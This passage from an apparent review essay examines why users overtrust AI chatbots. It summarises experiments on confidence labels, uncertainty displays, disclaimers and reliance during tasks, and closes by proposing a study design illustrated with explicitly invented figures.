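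People who saw the diagram were less likely than those who saw no uncertainty information to click on links (32% against 56%) or search the web (25% against 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram gave people enough information to judge reliability without outside sources. But their accuracy didn't improve either, so the diagram may have replaced some of their checking, even though it was meant to make them careful.

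The increase in agreement only just reached statistical significance. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences. It is perhaps less surprising that accuracy did not improve, since the model's uncertainty estimates were often too low even for wrong answers.

The wording used to express uncertainty can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Users may take the first as a comment on that answer and the second as a general caution.

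### Confidence labels and learning the truth

Warren and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each participant saw a screenshot of one conversation, about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Most versions also signalled high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or the wording of the answer.

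Participants rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence signals at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and answers with low-confidence signals at 3.62, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. But whether an answer was right made no more difference, with right answers averaging 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. One of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, which would probably kill it.

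Wording had a much clearer influence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Their participants read 40 explanations that varied in certainty, so the contrast was easy to notice, whereas each person in the later study saw a single example. Most of the signals in the later study were also small additions below the answer rather than part of it. The earlier design is probably more relevant to the infallibility hypothesis, because people usually read many answers from the same chatbot. But it may exaggerate the effect for a chatbot that always sounds equally certain.

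Next, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. The type of signal no longer made a significant difference to trust, but trust fell further on average when the chatbot had signalled high confidence (0.57 points) than when it had signalled low confidence (0.41). The researchers suggest that a confident error breaks an expectation that the signal created. A vendor's promise of perfect accuracy could likewise make users lose more trust after an error.

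Accuracy outweighed presentation once people knew about it, but in daily use nobody tells them which answers were wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and the user notices only 5 of the 20 errors. The chatbot then appears to be right 95% of the time, so the user overestimates its accuracy by 15 percentage points without hearing any claim that AI is infallible. Confident wording could increase the overestimate by making errors harder to notice.

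### Standing warnings and claims about reliability

Many chatbots display a permanent warning that they can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users often accept wrong answers despite such warnings. The warnings may still have some effect, since people might accept even more wrong answers without them. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced overtrust.

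Like a disclaimer that a developer trains into every answer, a standing warning can lower a user's overall confidence but can't show which answer to doubt. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and the user believes it is right 90%, a warning that lowers the estimate by 10 points removes the overtrust. The same warning would make the estimate less accurate for a user who already underestimates the chatbot, as participants in the X-ray and loan experiments underestimated their advisers.

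A model can express confidence in a single answer ("I am sure that the answer is A") or make a general claim about itself ("I rarely make mistakes"). Metzger and colleagues' disclaimers come closest to the general kind, though they are modest rather than boastful. To test boastful claims, researchers could give two groups the same answers from the same chatbot and vary only its reply to the question "How reliable are you?" Any difference in trust would come from the self-description.

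Users might also take such a claim to mean more than it does. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, some of whom understood a confidence score as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that came from a source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Reliance in longer tasks and real conversations

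A single screenshot or quiz question leaves out much of how people work with chatbots. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and checked how many remained in the finished work.

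People who let more errors through tended to skip the instructions and copy whole passages. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it but accepted it anyway, so they had evidently not assumed that everything it wrote was true. The time limit may also have contributed, because the researchers chose it so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish. The study shows which behaviours accompanied overreliance, but not what caused them.

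Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied conversations outside the laboratory. They used a language model to classify the user's next message in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections. Among replies to a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed it, and the rest continued without doing either. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with both reactions, slightly more with requests for support.

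A user who carries on doesn't necessarily believe the answer, since they might check it elsewhere without telling the chatbot. The association with uncertainty might also arise because models express doubt mostly on difficult questions, where users would be more careful anyway.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers that drew such replies appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written web address. Some conversations may have lost their links when users shared them. Even so, these appeals could encourage overtrust, because an answer can seem authoritative without making any claim about AI's reliability or giving the reader a way to inspect its sources.

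### Three causes of overtrust

People may overtrust a chatbot because of what they have heard about AI, because of how it words its answers, or because of their own experience of its accuracy. The main experiments varied these causes as follows:

| | What people have heard | Wording or display | Experience of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | Indirectly, by calling the adviser an AI, an expert or a novice | Not varied | Varied, with and without errors |
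| Steyvers and colleagues | Not varied | Varied certainty and length | Not varied |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Not varied | Varied how the uncertainty appeared | Not varied |
| Warren and colleagues | Not varied | Varied confidence signals and sources | Varied, by revealing whether the answer was right |

The evidence is strongest for wording and experience, because the researchers assigned them at random. It is most indirect for the first cause, participants' existing beliefs about AI, which is the cause closest to infallibility claims. Calling an adviser an AI brings these beliefs to mind, and they may come from advertisements, films, colleagues or previous use. The label's effect shows that the beliefs matter, but not where they came from. In the experiments with human experts, the label "AI" lowered trust.

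Another approach is to measure people's beliefs before they use the system. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Some of them had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI a week earlier, so the task couldn't have influenced their answers. But people who think highly of AI may also differ in their experience with computers or their willingness to do tedious checks, so a study would have to change people's beliefs to show that those beliefs cause overreliance.

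The causes can also reinforce one another. Someone who has heard that AI is objective may not check an answer that sounds confident, so they may never discover it was wrong. Their experience then seems to confirm the claim. People who have caught a chatbot inventing something may discount both its tone and its maker's advertising. Several participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study, including some who saw no uncertainty scores, said they checked the answers because AI had misled them before.

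### Overtrust that bypasses the training data

An advertisement in a model's training data can also reach the model's users directly, and removing it from the data would not change its effect on them. A lawyer who reads that a research tool is "hallucination-free" may stop checking its citations even if the tool's model was never trained on the advertisement and hedges every answer.

The direct route also makes surveys hard to interpret. If people who often encounter claims that AI is infallible trust chatbots more, the cause could be the claims they read, the models that learned from the same text, or both. Public metaphors for AI have the same ambiguity, because someone who compares AI to a god might have picked up the idea from the news or from a chatbot.

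An experiment could separate the routes by varying what people read and what the model was trained on. One model would be trained on documents claiming that AI rarely errs and another on neutral documents, as in the direct test described earlier. Half the users of each model would first read an article that makes the same claim, and the other half a neutral one. All of them would then estimate how often the model is right. Suppose both models are in fact right 70% of the time. These invented estimates show what the results might look like:

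| | Model trained on neutral documents | Model trained on infallibility claims |
|---|---|---|
| Users who read a neutral article | 75% | 79% |
| Users who read an infallibility claim | 85% | 89% |

Here the article raises trust by 10 points whichever model people use, and the model's training raises it by 4 points whichever article they read. Users who read the infallibility claim and then use the neutral model overestimate its accuracy by 15 points, although its training text contained no such claims. If the combined effect were larger than 14 points, the article and the training would be reinforcing each other.

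As in the direct test, the researchers would need several separately trained models of each kind, because recruiting more users for a single pair would show only how those two models differed. They would also need to let people use the models long enough to see some errors, because an article read in a laboratory might stop influencing people after the model's first obvious mistake.
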